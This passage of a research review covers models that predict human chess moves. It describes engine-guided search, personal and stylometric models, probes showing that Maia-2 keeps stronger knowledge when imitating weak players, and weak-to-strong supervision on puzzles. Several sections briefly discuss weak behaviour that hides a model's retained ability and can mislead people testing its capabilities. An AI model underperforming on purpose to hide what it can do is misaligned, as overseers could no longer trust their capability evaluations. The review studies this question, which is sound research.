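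Search can also make the predictions much less accurate. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the twentieth century. Adding a search of 100 simulations lowered its accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3%. No setting that Jacob and colleagues tried lowered accuracy by more than four points, so a weak penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Maia-2's estimates of who is winning, which guided the search, may be poor in master games. The search did bring the model closer to the players on a measure of overall style that Sogliuzzo and colleagues devised, but they caution that it may only have smoothed the distribution of moves.

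### Allie: more search where people think longer

People play some moves immediately and think about others for a long time. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave Allie an extra output that predicts how many seconds a person would spend on the move. Allie multiplies this prediction by a constant to decide how many lines to search, with an average of 50 per position. The predicted times correlated with the real ones at 0.70. Allie's policy and value also come entirely from human games.

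Zhang and colleagues had Maia and several versions of Allie play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie without search performed like a player rated 2136, and Maia like one rated 2138. Searching 50 lines for every move raised Allie's performance to 2318. Using the same amount of search on average, but more of it on moves where a human was predicted to think longer, raised it to 2528. Across all levels, this version's performance differed from its opponents' ratings by an average of 49 points, compared with 127 for Allie without search.

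Move-matching accuracy barely changed, and the time-based search improved it only for players rated about 2300 and above. Strength can therefore differ by almost 400 rating points with a negligible difference in accuracy.

### Matilda: human candidates, engine scores

Allie's search relies on its own human-trained policy and value. Matilda instead separates the human model from the search and combines their outputs in four steps:

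1. Maia-3, which stays fixed, gives every legal move a score, and Matilda takes the 16 highest-scoring moves as candidates. Even for players above 3000, these include the move the person played in 99.7% of positions.
2. Stockfish evaluates the candidates to a depth of 14. For each one, Matilda receives the evaluation, the loss in centipawns compared with the best candidate, and the rank.
3. A small transformer with 1.7 million parameters compares the candidates and computes an adjustment for each. It also receives information from Maia-3 about the position, the time limits of the game and, optionally, a vector that represents the player.
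4. Matilda adds the adjustments to Maia-3's scores and converts the sums into probabilities.

If ℓ is Maia-3's score for a move and δ the adjustment, the probability of move a is

p(a) = exp(ℓₐ + δₐ) / Σ_b exp(ℓ_b + δ_b)

where the sum runs over all legal moves and δ is zero for moves outside the 16. Before training, every adjustment is zero, so Matilda's predictions are identical to Maia-3's. Training then favours adjustments that raise the probability of the human's move.

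The main measure is prediction loss, the average of −ln p over the moves people played, where p is the probability the model gave each move. This equals the logarithm of perplexity. The middle column of the table compares the full model with Maia-3. The last column comes from a smaller paired test of what the engine scores contribute.

| Players' rating | Reduction in loss, compared with Maia-3 | Reduction due to engine scores in the paired test |
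|---|---|---|
| 2500–2800 | 0.5–0.6% | not tested |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| 3000 and above | 21.9% | 9.6% |

These figures mix blitz games with slower rapid games, which were not in Maia-3's training data. In blitz alone, the reduction above 3000 was 18.5%, and accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%.

In the paired test, two versions of the model learned from the same games with the same random seed, but only one received engine scores. The version without engine scores improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, so extra training on elite games explains little of the gain. Scores from Leela, which searches differently from Stockfish, helped about as much as Stockfish's up to a rating of 3000 and somewhat less above it.

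The jump at 2800 is partly an effect of the study's design. Among positions from players rated between 2500 and 2800, only a small share, from rapid games, had engine scores. The tiny gain in that range is therefore weak evidence about how much those players calculate.

### Does expertise split into recognition and calculation?

According to *Matilda*, the results divide expert play into recognizing plausible moves, which Maia-3 does, and checking them by calculation, which the engine does. The most direct evidence comes from positions where Maia-3's top move was at least a pawn worse than the engine's best move and the human played the engine's move. In these positions, using the engine's scores reduced the prediction loss by 41%. Players rated above 3000 avoided Maia-3's top move 83% of the time when it was at least a pawn worse than the engine's.

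But these were only 886 of about 49,000 positions. Most of the total gain came from positions where Maia-3's top prediction was sound and the human played the engine's top move. When the human played anything else, which was about half the time, the engine scores made the predictions roughly 4% worse. So much of what the network learned is that elite players often choose the engine's top move, which they may find by calculation or recognise at sight.

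The engine may also be making up for a shortage of data. Maia-3's training put all games above 2600 into a single rating band, with no more games than any other band, so the network had little data for learning how a player rated 3000 differs from one rated 2700. In one test position, raising the rating input to 3200 cut the probability of the network's top move from 0.65 to 0.27, a change that the training data cannot justify.

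The effect of the clock also fits poorly with the calculation account. Calculation takes time, but Matilda's advantage over Maia-3 was larger when players had less than ten seconds left (4.1%) than when they had more than a minute (2.6%). This comparison is confounded too, because Maia-3's training left out moves made under time pressure.

A replication in Go used KataGo's human-imitation network to propose moves and a KataGo search to score them. Using the scores reduced the loss by 1.8% for professionals in 2014–15 and 2.2% for professionals in 2025, a difference within the margin of error. The earlier games predate AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, so those players could not have memorised their moves from superhuman programs. The scores made no measurable difference for amateurs of 5 dan and above, but the comparison with professionals is unreliable because the amateurs' positions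 were given a smaller search that scored only about a third of the candidate moves.

Engine analysis clearly helps to predict elite players' moves, and in Go it helps even when the players had not studied with engines. It is much less clear that it helps by approximating the calculation players do in their heads. A better test would start with a model of human play trained on ample data from elite players, then compare how much engine analysis improves its predictions for moves played instantly and for moves the players thought about.

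### Most accounts rated above 3000 are not human experts

Players in rated Lichess games may be programs. *Matilda* checked every account in its data against Lichess's records and found 1,127 official bot accounts, which openly run engines, and 1,777 accounts that Lichess had flagged for violating its terms of service, chiefly by cheating. Together, these accounts made up 12–42% of the unfiltered data in the 2800s, 59–77% in the 2900s and 76–98% above 3000, but almost none of the data from players rated 1000 to 2500. After filtering, two years of games above 3000 came from only 154 accounts.

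Without this filter, a model of "human experts rated 3000" would mostly be a model of engines. Experiments that used it as the expert would overestimate what strong people can do, and might find that experts agree with Stockfish only because the supposed experts were running Stockfish. Balancing the data by rating, as Monroe and colleagues did for Maia-3, gives extra weight to the rare games at the top, which makes the problem worse unless bots and cheats are removed first.

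Filtering cannot remove cheats whom Lichess has not caught, and their moves would also make engine scores look useful for predicting people. Undetected cheats are unlikely to explain Matilda's whole gain, since predictions improved for 91% of the individual players above 3000. Cheating is less of a risk in tournament games between named players. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) used a Lichess archive of such games to model eight elite grandmasters.

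### Models of one person

A model trained on a rating band also averages over people who play quite differently. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) took the Maia network for players rated 1900 and trained a separate copy on each of 400 people's games. On average, the personal networks were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the Maia network nearest to the player's rating. The gain persisted well beyond the opening, so the networks had not simply memorised each person's favourite first moves.

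The method needs many games from each player. Accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.0% for players with 40,000 games, and from 53.2% to 55.0% for players with 5,000. For players with 1,000 games it fell from 52.7% to 49.7%, probably because the network overfit the small sample. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take about 1,000 hours.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the number of games needed from a player to about 20 with a system called Maia4All. They first retrained Maia-2 on very active players from every rating band, called "prototypes", replacing the vector for each player's band with one for that player. This makes the network sensitive to differences between people as well as between ratings. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes whose moves are most similar to that player's and averages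 their vectors. Training on the new player's games then adjusts only that average.

With 20 games, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. That gain is about what the older method achieved with 5,000 games, but well below what it achieved with 20,000 or more. Both stages matter, since adjusting a vector in the original Maia-2 reached only 51.9%. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) extends the vector-per-person approach to 47,864 chess players in one shared model.

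Personal models add less for the strongest players. Sogliuzzo and colleagues raised average accuracy on their 16 historical players only from 45.0% to 45.5%. Hanna trained two kinds of personal model for the eight grandmasters. Each player's own model always fitted their unseen games better than the other seven did, but it typically raised the probability of the move played by less than 1% in relative terms. Hanna also had the models play each other and compared their games with real games between the same grandmasters that were left out of training. One kind of model reproduced the players' openings much better than a general model did, but its results matched the real ones only as well as the general model's. The other kind matched the real results slightly better.

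Personal models may help less with strong players because good positions often have only a few acceptable moves. In Matilda's tests, a personal vector reduced the loss by 1.4% for players rated 1000 to 1250 but by only 0.3% for those rated 2250 to 2500. The reduction was larger again above 2900, but there the vector probably also carries information about strength that Maia-3's rating input doesn't provide.

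### Which mistakes a player makes

Personal models can also identify players, a task known as behavioural stylometry. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 of their networks on 100 games by one player and picked the network with the most correct predictions. This was the player's own network 98% of the time. Accuracy fell to 95% without the first ten ply of each game and to 55% without the first thirty, so opening habits help identify a player, but later moves do too.

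An advantage of a few percentage points is enough to identify the right network because a hundred games contain so many moves. If the right network predicts 55% of 3,000 moves and a wrong one predicts 50%, the right network makes 150 more correct predictions, while chance typically shifts each total by only about 27.

*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to identify players without training a separate network for each one. Its model turns each game into a list of 512 numbers and is trained to give games by the same person similar lists. The average of a person's lists serves as their signature. With 100 labelled games per player, the method found the right person among thousands of candidates 98% of the time. It also worked on grandmasters when trained only on amateurs.

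In the earlier experiment with 400 personal networks, McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tried to identify players from their blunders alone. The networks identified 98.9% of the players, slightly more than with all moves. A simpler classifier that received only the size of each error, in centipawns, identified at most 1.4%. Players are therefore much easier to recognise by which mistakes they make than by how large those mistakes are. A rating leaves out this information because it reflects only how much a player's mistakes hurt their results overall.

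A simulated supervisor rated 1500 reproduces mistakes that are common among players at that level. A real player rated 1500 also has individual habits, such as overlooking a particular kind of threat. If that player labels all the training data, the habit recurs throughout the labels, and a student can learn it as if it were correct play. If many players with the same rating labeled the data instead, each player's habits would affect fewer of the labels.

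## Does a model imitating a weak player still hold stronger knowledge?

Maia-2 and Maia-3 each use a single network for all ratings. The same network can blunder in a position when given a rating of 1100 and find the best move when given 2000. At the lower rating, the network's internal calculations may lack the information needed to avoid the blunder, or they may contain it without using it to choose the move.

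The difference matters when such a model serves as a weak supervisor, because a simulated novice that keeps an expert's knowledge may reveal it when the task changes, for example from choosing moves to judging advice. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied this problem in language models that played schoolchildren so that teachers could practise. They selected 130 conversations in which annotators had found at least one answer that did not fit the pupil's assigned knowledge. In a third-grade subtraction exercise, 67% of these answers showed knowledge or methods that the pupil should have lacked. The researchers then gave the same model the questions that had led to such slips. It slipped again 62% of the time when given the question alone, and 70–90% when the question followed a conversation.

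*HACHIMI-II* (2026) traces the problem to role-play, which requires a model to suppress knowledge it has, and recommends predicting the learner's behaviour instead. Maia-2 learned, without role-play, to predict the moves of players at each rating, along with game results and basic facts such as which moves are legal. It is therefore a good test of whether prediction avoids the problem.

Weak behaviour can also mislead people testing what a model can do. If the knowledge is still there, a different prompt or a little retraining may restore the stronger performance.

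### Two hypotheses and a million blunders

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested two explanations for why Maia-2 plays worse at low ratings. The first is that the network's internal state contains less information about the features of the position that matter. The second is that the information is there at every rating, but the rating changes how it influences the choice of move.

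The researchers ran Maia-2 at all 11 of its rating settings on Lichess positions with Stockfish evaluations. In 2.28 million positions, the prediction switched from an inferior move to the engine's best move as the rating rose, and never switched back. They kept the 1,147,280 of these in which the move at the lowest setting was a blunder. The results therefore apply only to mistakes that Maia-2 stops making by its highest setting. The stronger knowledge here is that of online players rated 2000 and above, not an engine's.

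To measure knowledge, Jiao and colleagues defined 172 chess concepts, each a yes-or-no fact that a program can compute from the current board without looking ahead. Of these, 128 are about whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The rest cover forks, pins, king and queen safety, and features such as having two bishops. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rated move addressed at least one concept that the low-rated move did not, so the list is relevant to the blunders.

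### Linear probes

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that tries to read a fact from a network's internal state. After each of Maia-2's two attention blocks, that state can be summarised as 1,024 numbers, z₁ to z₁₀₂₄. For a given concept, the probe learns a weight for each number and answers "present" when

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄z₁₀₂₄ + b > 0

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b, while the network stays fixed. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, block and rating setting. They used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would be right half the time.

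The probes averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first block and 95.9% after the second. The standard deviation of a concept's accuracy across rating settings averaged only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one setting and tested at the others averaged 95.6% and 95.4% after the two blocks. Even probes trained at the highest setting were about 93% accurate at the lowest. The model therefore stores the information in much the same form at every rating, contrary to the first hypothesis.

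Maia-2's design helps explain this result. The rating enters only in the attention blocks, after a first stage has analysed the board, so what that stage computes about threats and pins is the same at every rating setting. The probes show that this information is still present after two further blocks.

The result also depends on which concepts are probed. Tang and colleagues ran a smaller set of probes when they introduced Maia-2. The probes detected simple facts, such as whether the player has two bishops or can capture the enemy queen, equally well at all ratings, but they recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position better at higher ratings. Both of those simple facts are among the 172 concepts, while Jiao and colleagues left out concepts like the overall evaluation because labelling them requires an engine's judgement. A sense of who is winning is arguably closer to what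 separates strong players from weak ones than the number of bishops is, and some of it seems to be missing at low ratings.

### Information that a network does not use

A successful probe shows that information is in a network's internal state, not that the network uses it (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021). For example, the state may contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later stages never access (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this by removing internal features from a model. Removing those that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output much more often than removing those that only the probe relied on.

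A chess model can represent a concept that hardly affects its moves, and it can play very well even when human concepts are harder to detect in its later layers. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. A probe could tell whether a piece was pinned, but altering the internal state along the direction for pins rarely changed the recommended move. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probed the same model for strategic concepts such as control of the centre. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers and fell to 50–65% in the later ones, which are closer to the choice of move.

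The second hypothesis supposes that Maia-2 makes little use of some of its information at low ratings, so a lack of use is consistent with it. But because of that lack of use, probes alone cannot show whether the information would be enough for better moves, so Jiao and colleagues had to intervene in the network to find out.

### Recovering the best move

In their main intervention, the researchers retrained only the output layer. This layer turns the 1,024 numbers into a score for each move and contains 8.2% of Maia-2's parameters. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had at least 500 suitable positions. They always trained toward the best move, which Maia-2 already predicts at its highest setting, and tested the layers on positions not used in training.

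Their second intervention, feature steering, changed the network's internal states rather than its weights. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents an internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers found the features most closely associated with each concept, multiplied their activity by up to 20 and fed the result back into Maia-2. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

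The table gives the share of positions in which Maia-2 predicted the best move.

| Rating setting | Unmodified | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
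| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The unmodified Maia-2 scores low in the lowest band because the researchers chose positions that it gets wrong at its lowest setting. Retraining still produced a large improvement, cutting the blunder rate from 52.5% to 8.0% at the settings where Maia-2 had been getting a position wrong.

### Did retraining find knowledge or add it?

The retrained layers learned from correct answers, so some of their success might come from that training rather than from knowledge already in the network. Jiao and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they trained the output layers only on internal states from the highest rating setting, then applied them at the lowest, where accuracy still reached 80.0%. In the second, they applied each retrained layer to positions chosen for other concepts. From the 1200–1399 band upwards, the layers did worse on average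 than the unmodified network, so retraining had not simply produced a stronger player.

The first control is good evidence that low-rated and high-rated states are similar enough for a method that reads the best move from one to mostly work on the other. The result of the second may instead reflect habits the output layer learned during retraining. For example, the researchers trained and tested the output layer for an underdefended enemy piece on e5 only on positions where the best move deals with that piece, typically by capturing it. The layer could gain a good deal of accuracy by learning to favour captures on e5, which would also make it worse elsewhere. At least 27 of the 71 concepts are tied to a single square in this way. Retraining the output layer of an untrained network on the same positions would show how much of the gain comes from such habits. *Emergent World Models and Latent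 Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) used this kind of baseline for probes. A probe for whether a player was strong or weak reached 90.5% accuracy on a trained model, but also 69.3% on one with random weights.

Feature steering avoids some of this difficulty because it trains no new output layer, although the researchers tuned its strength to maximize the number of best moves. Probe accuracy rose by only 0.86 points on average, so steering improved the moves without adding much of the information the probes measured. The random control is weak because most features are inactive in any given position. Multiplying their zero values by 20 changes nothing, so amplifying random features may barely alter the network's state. Steering with a related but wrong concept would be a harder test. In the study of pins, a direction for the broader concept of a king lined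 up with an enemy bishop, rook or queen had a larger effect on the output than the direction for pins.

Karvonen's own steering experiment supports the same general conclusion without supplying any correct moves. The model was a small language model trained to continue written records of human games, without players' ratings. Karvonen made one "skill vector" by subtracting the model's average internal state in weak players' games from its average in strong players' games, and derived a similar one from the probe. Adding a skill vector to the model hardly helped in normal games. But when games began with 20 random moves, it raised the win rate against the weakest setting of Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. Perhaps the random moves looked like weak play, so the model kept playing that way although it could play better.

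The phrase "the same knowledge, used differently" only partly describes Maia-2. Its output layer is identical at every rating and does not receive the rating directly, so if the predicted move for a position changes with the rating, the 1,024 numbers that reach this layer must have changed. The fact that a rook is under attack remains readable at every rating, but the signal that moving the rook is best is not always strong enough for the output layer to select that move. Whether to call this missing or unused knowledge is partly a matter of definition.

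Jiao and colleagues caution that retraining shows what can be recovered from the low-rated states, but not where in the network the rating normally takes effect, and that their second hypothesis may not be the whole explanation. They also note that their concepts leave out planning several moves ahead, and that the results do not show that language models work the same way or that a model with weak outputs is deliberately hiding its abilities.

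### Deeper layers at higher ratings

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, looked for the calculations that influence Maia-3's moves. The version studied has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side. Litman removed each head's output in turn, at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, and measured how much the network's score for a particular move changed. The average depth of the calculation is then

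depth = Σ (layer number × effect of removing heads in that layer) / Σ (effect of removing heads in that layer)

If only layers 2 and 5 mattered, and mattered equally, the depth would be 3.5.

The main test used forks in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. In positions where the fork was the network's top choice at every rating, the depth rose with each step up in rating, by a total of 0.52 layers for pawn and rook forks, 0.55 for bishop forks and 0.88 for knight forks. The calculation therefore changed even when the chosen move did not. Quiet moves also shifted deeper, as did blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. Because blunders became less probable as the rating rose, growing confidence in a good move does not explain the shift.

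One early head contributed about the same amount to the score for forks at every rating. The effects of two later heads that matter for knight forks grew to between four and eight times their original size, and at 2500 these heads accounted for 30% of the total. Litman suggests that the early head performs a general calculation, such as locating valuable pieces, while the later ones are more specialised.

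The two accounts are compatible. Jiao and colleagues found that basic information about the board is available at all ratings, and Litman found that later calculations have more influence on the move at high ratings. A network could represent the same threats at every rating but process them further at high ratings, which would fit the second hypothesis for simple concepts. But if the later heads compute something new, such as the consequences of a fork, the network's state at a low rating lacks that result, as the first hypothesis predicts for more complex knowledge. Litman has not established what those heads compute.

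The studies are also hard to compare directly. Much of Litman's shift happened at ratings that Maia-2 groups together. Between 1100 and 2000, the depth rose by only 0.12 to 0.29 layers, depending on the piece. Maia-3 receives the rating at its first layer, so its design doesn't keep any layer constant across ratings. Running the 172 probes on Maia-3 would be a stricter test of whether low ratings leave the concepts intact.

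### Human novices

Both studies are about networks, and the evidence on people points the other way. Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise-dependent mental representation in chess*, asked 51 players which of 15 diagrams showed the same tactical idea. Experts, rated 1850 or above, grouped forks with forks and pins with pins. Novices, rated below 1200 or with at most 100 games behind them, put a fork with a pin and a skewer with a pin. (A skewer attacks two pieces in a line, with the more valuable one in front.)

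In *Lower-Dimensional, Optimized Representations of High-Level Information in Chess Experts*, Costantino, Bilalic and Op de Beeck (2025) scanned the brains of 20 experts and 20 novices as they looked at 40 positions. Patterns of brain activity reflected the visual similarity of the boards equally well in both groups. But they reflected whether a position was checkmate, and what kind, more strongly in experts, even though all the novices could recognise checkmate.

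Brain scans, like probes, show what information is present but not how people use it, and sorting diagrams is different from noticing a fork during a game. Still, weak players seem to differ from strong ones in how they represent a position as well as in how they act on it. This is a reason to doubt that Maia-2 represents positions as a novice does, however well it predicts a novice's moves. Maia-2 learned from players of every level, so it isn't limited to a novice's experience.

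Litman compares the shift to deeper layers with a finding that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise, although a network layer is not equivalent to a move of calculation. The finding comes from a version of four-in-a-row played on a 4-by-9 board, which *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* also uses as the basis for its model of expert play. In chess, however, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters and lesser experts both looked an average of 3.5 moves ahead. According to *Cortical thickness and functional connectivity changes in Chinese chess experts*, the grandmasters differed in concentrating on promising lines.

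### Choosing a simulated novice

How much the retained knowledge matters depends on what an experiment uses from the model. If researchers use only its moves as training labels, that knowledge can reach the student only through those moves, which researchers can compare with real players' moves.

The risk that stronger knowledge will resurface is greater if researchers retrain the simulated novice for a new task, such as judging an engine's advice. Results from Maia-2's output layer suggest that a small amount of training could restore much of the stronger play. The original Maia network for players rated 1100 is a safer starting point because it learned only from games between players at that level. For language models, *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) explores removing the knowledge, since models that rely mainly on a prompt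 tend to drift back towards expert answers. In either case, researchers could retrain the output layer on correct answers before the experiment to see how much of the stronger ability returns.

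## Can labels from a weak supervisor bring out a strong model's chess ability?

A language model trained on many chess games may play worse than it could, because nobody has trained it to find the best move. Training it on solved puzzles brings out more of its ability. In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested whether training it on a much weaker model's answers, many of them wrong, also brings out that ability. The weak model stands in for people who may have to train systems on tasks they can't reliably do themselves.

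The experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor answers new problems. Its answers, including the mistakes, are the weak labels.
3. Researchers train a larger model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone.
4. They train another copy of the larger model on correct answers. This is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the model can do when its supervision is good.

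All three models then take the same test. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor solves 30% of the test puzzles, the student 42% and the ceiling 60%. The student has closed 12 points of the 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

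The formula leaves out how well the student did before training. If the larger model in this example could already solve 45% of the puzzles, the weak labels made it worse, although the PGR is still 0.4.

The PGR won't necessarily be above zero, because training rewards the student for matching the supervisor. With unlimited labels, a student that matched them perfectly would repeat every mistake. But a student that already understands chess well may find the correct labels easier to learn than the wrong ones, which may follow no pattern it can detect. In that case, training mainly teaches the student which of its abilities to use.

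### Chess puzzles in the 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The prompt listed the moves of a game up to the puzzle position, and the model had to give the first move of the solution. In one easy puzzle, rated 695, Black gives up the queen for a rook so that Black's rook can mate after White recaptures. The model had to find only the queen move.

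Each weak supervisor trained on 50,000 Lichess puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 with its most probable move. The student trained on those labels for five epochs. The test set was a further 5,000 puzzles.

The PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor was only slightly smaller than the student. For any given supervisor, the PGR fell as the student grew, because the ceiling kept rising while the weakly trained student's accuracy levelled off. On language tasks, by contrast, larger students recovered more of the gap.

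The models' pretraining data included chess games, though only those of players rated 1800 or higher, and the larger models could solve many puzzles without further training. Some students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors performed worse after training than before it. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller ones did, so they were not simply copying them. They chose different moves but did not find the best one often enough to benefit.

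Burns and colleagues also trained models on entirely correct labels, but only for easy puzzles, with a maximum rating between 800 and 1300. The models improved on the test set as a whole, often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. So even a supervisor that never makes a mistake may fail to bring out a model's ability on hard problems if it can label only easy ones.

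### Several small steps instead of one large one

Since small gaps between supervisor and student gave better results, Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping. They used the weak supervisor's labels to train a slightly larger model, then used that model's labels to train a larger one, and so on up to the final student. There were two intermediate models, and each step used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles.

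An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose the first supervisor solves 30% of puzzles and the ceilings of the three models above it are 40%, 50% and 60%. If the supervisor labels data for the largest model directly, with a PGR of 0.1, that model reaches 33%. If each model instead learns from the one below it, with a PGR of 0.4 at each step, the three models reach 34%, 40.4% and 48.2%. The final PGR, measured from the original supervisor, is 0.61.

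The results followed this pattern. Bootstrapping raised the PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. Bootstrapping helped little or not at all on the language and preference tasks, where the PGR had not fallen as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

### Learning which labels to trust

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, left the student's training as it was and chose which weak labels to train on. Their method predicts whether a label is correct from the supervisor's internal state, since a model's state may contain signs of an error that its answer does not show. They tested it on Lichess puzzles with two families of open models, OLMo2 and Qwen3:

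1. They trained the smallest model in each family on 10,000 solved puzzles. Without this training it often failed to produce a valid move at all.
2. This supervisor answered other puzzles. For each answer, the researchers saved the numbers in its last layer at the final piece of text it generated (1,024 numbers for the smallest Qwen3 model).
3. On puzzles with known solutions, they trained a small network, the trust function, to estimate from these numbers the probability that the supervisor's move was correct.
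4. They applied the trust function to puzzles without solutions and kept the 50,000 labels with the highest scores.
5. The student went through these labels once. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA.

For the Qwen3 supervisor, the trust function gave a correct label a higher score than a wrong one about 91% of the time. Of the labels the function kept, 95% were correct, although the supervisor solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles. At 6.9% accuracy, the supervisor would have to label about 690,000 puzzles to produce enough correct answers, which is possible in chess but few other fields could supply that many problems.

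Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a percentage called "recovery" in brackets beside each accuracy. It is easy to mistake for the PGR, but it is the student's gain over its own untrained accuracy divided by the gain from training on correct labels. In chess, every model's untrained accuracy was 0%, so recovery is the student's accuracy divided by the ceiling's. For OLMo2-7B trained on unfiltered labels, that is 37.0 / 52.9, or 70%. The PGR measures both gains from the supervisor's accuracy of 28.5% instead, so it is (37.0 − 28.5) / (52.9 − 28.5), or 0.35.

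The table gives accuracy on the test puzzles and the PGRs calculated from it. The OLMo2 supervisor has 1 billion parameters and solved 28.5% of the puzzles; the Qwen3 supervisor has 0.6 billion and solved 6.9%. The "most confident" labels are those the supervisor gave the highest probability.

| Student | Unfiltered labels | Most confident labels | Most trusted labels | Correct labels | PGR, unfiltered | PGR, most trusted |
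|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 34.7% | 37.1% | 37.4% | 37.7% | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| OLMo2-7B | 37.0% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 52.9% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6% | 11.5% | 15.5% | 14.9% | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 23.0% | 25.4% | 23.0% | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 36.9% | 35.4% | 36.3% | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 37.0% | 0.89 | 1.03 |
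| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 0.95 | 1.13 |

Every student did better with labels filtered by trust than with unfiltered labels. The Qwen3 students did at least as well with filtered labels as with correct ones, except the 4B model, which fell slightly short. The two larger OLMo2 students still recovered only about half of the gap.

Filtering labels by the supervisor's confidence took less work and often did nearly as well. Burns and colleagues had found that selecting confident labels helped only when the weak labels were very poor, with about 60% correct, and stopped helping when 70% to 80% were correct. The labels here were far less accurate than that.

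### How can weak labels beat correct ones?

When a student trained on weak labels outscores one trained on correct labels (a PGR above 1), most of its advantage comes from which puzzles the filter selects. Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles that the trust function had selected for the Qwen3 students but replaced the weak labels with the official solutions. Qwen3-14B then scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the weak labels and well above the 39.9% from correct labels on randomly chosen puzzles. The model can therefore exceed the published ceiling with 50,000 correct labels.

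The filter favours easy puzzles. When the researchers used unfiltered labels with the same mix of puzzle ratings as the filtered ones, the 1.7B and 4B students improved to 24.8% and 29.7%, but the 8B and 14B students got slightly worse. Easier puzzles therefore explain some of the filter's benefit for the small students but none for the large ones, which evidently gain from something else, such as the higher share of correct labels.

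Replacing the weak labels with official solutions lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Some of the supervisor's "wrong" moves may be good alternatives, because Stockfish often rated them above the listed solution. But the replacement changed fewer than 5% of labels, and differences of this size may come from chance variation between training runs. With correct labels, Qwen3-4B scored 38.7% after 25,000 puzzles and only 36.3% after 50,000. The significance tests in *Trust Functions* account for which puzzles happened to be in the test, but not for variation between training runs.

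The method also needs correct labels. The trust function worked best when trained on 50,000 solved puzzles, as many as the ceiling model received, and the supervisor needed another 10,000. Researchers with that many solutions could train the student on them directly. With 1,000 solved puzzles, the trust function still ranked a correct label above a wrong one 84% of the time, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues do not report how well students learned from labels filtered that way. The trust function trained on chess also transferred poorly to multiple-choice questions, where it ranked the correct label higher only 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

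Combining the filter with bootstrapping, in which each Qwen3 student from 1.7B upwards supervised the next, gave the best results. With filtering at every step, the 14B model reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest supervisor. Without filtering, bootstrapping raised its score only from 38.1% to 39.1%.

### Why plain training looks better than in 2023

With unfiltered labels, Qwen3 students larger than their supervisor had PGRs of 0.68 to 0.95. In 2023, the PGR was near zero for weak supervisors and above 0.4 only when the gap between supervisor and student was small. The larger OLMo2 students had PGRs of 0.35 and 0.38, which are within the 2023 range, so most of the apparent progress is confined to the Qwen3 models.

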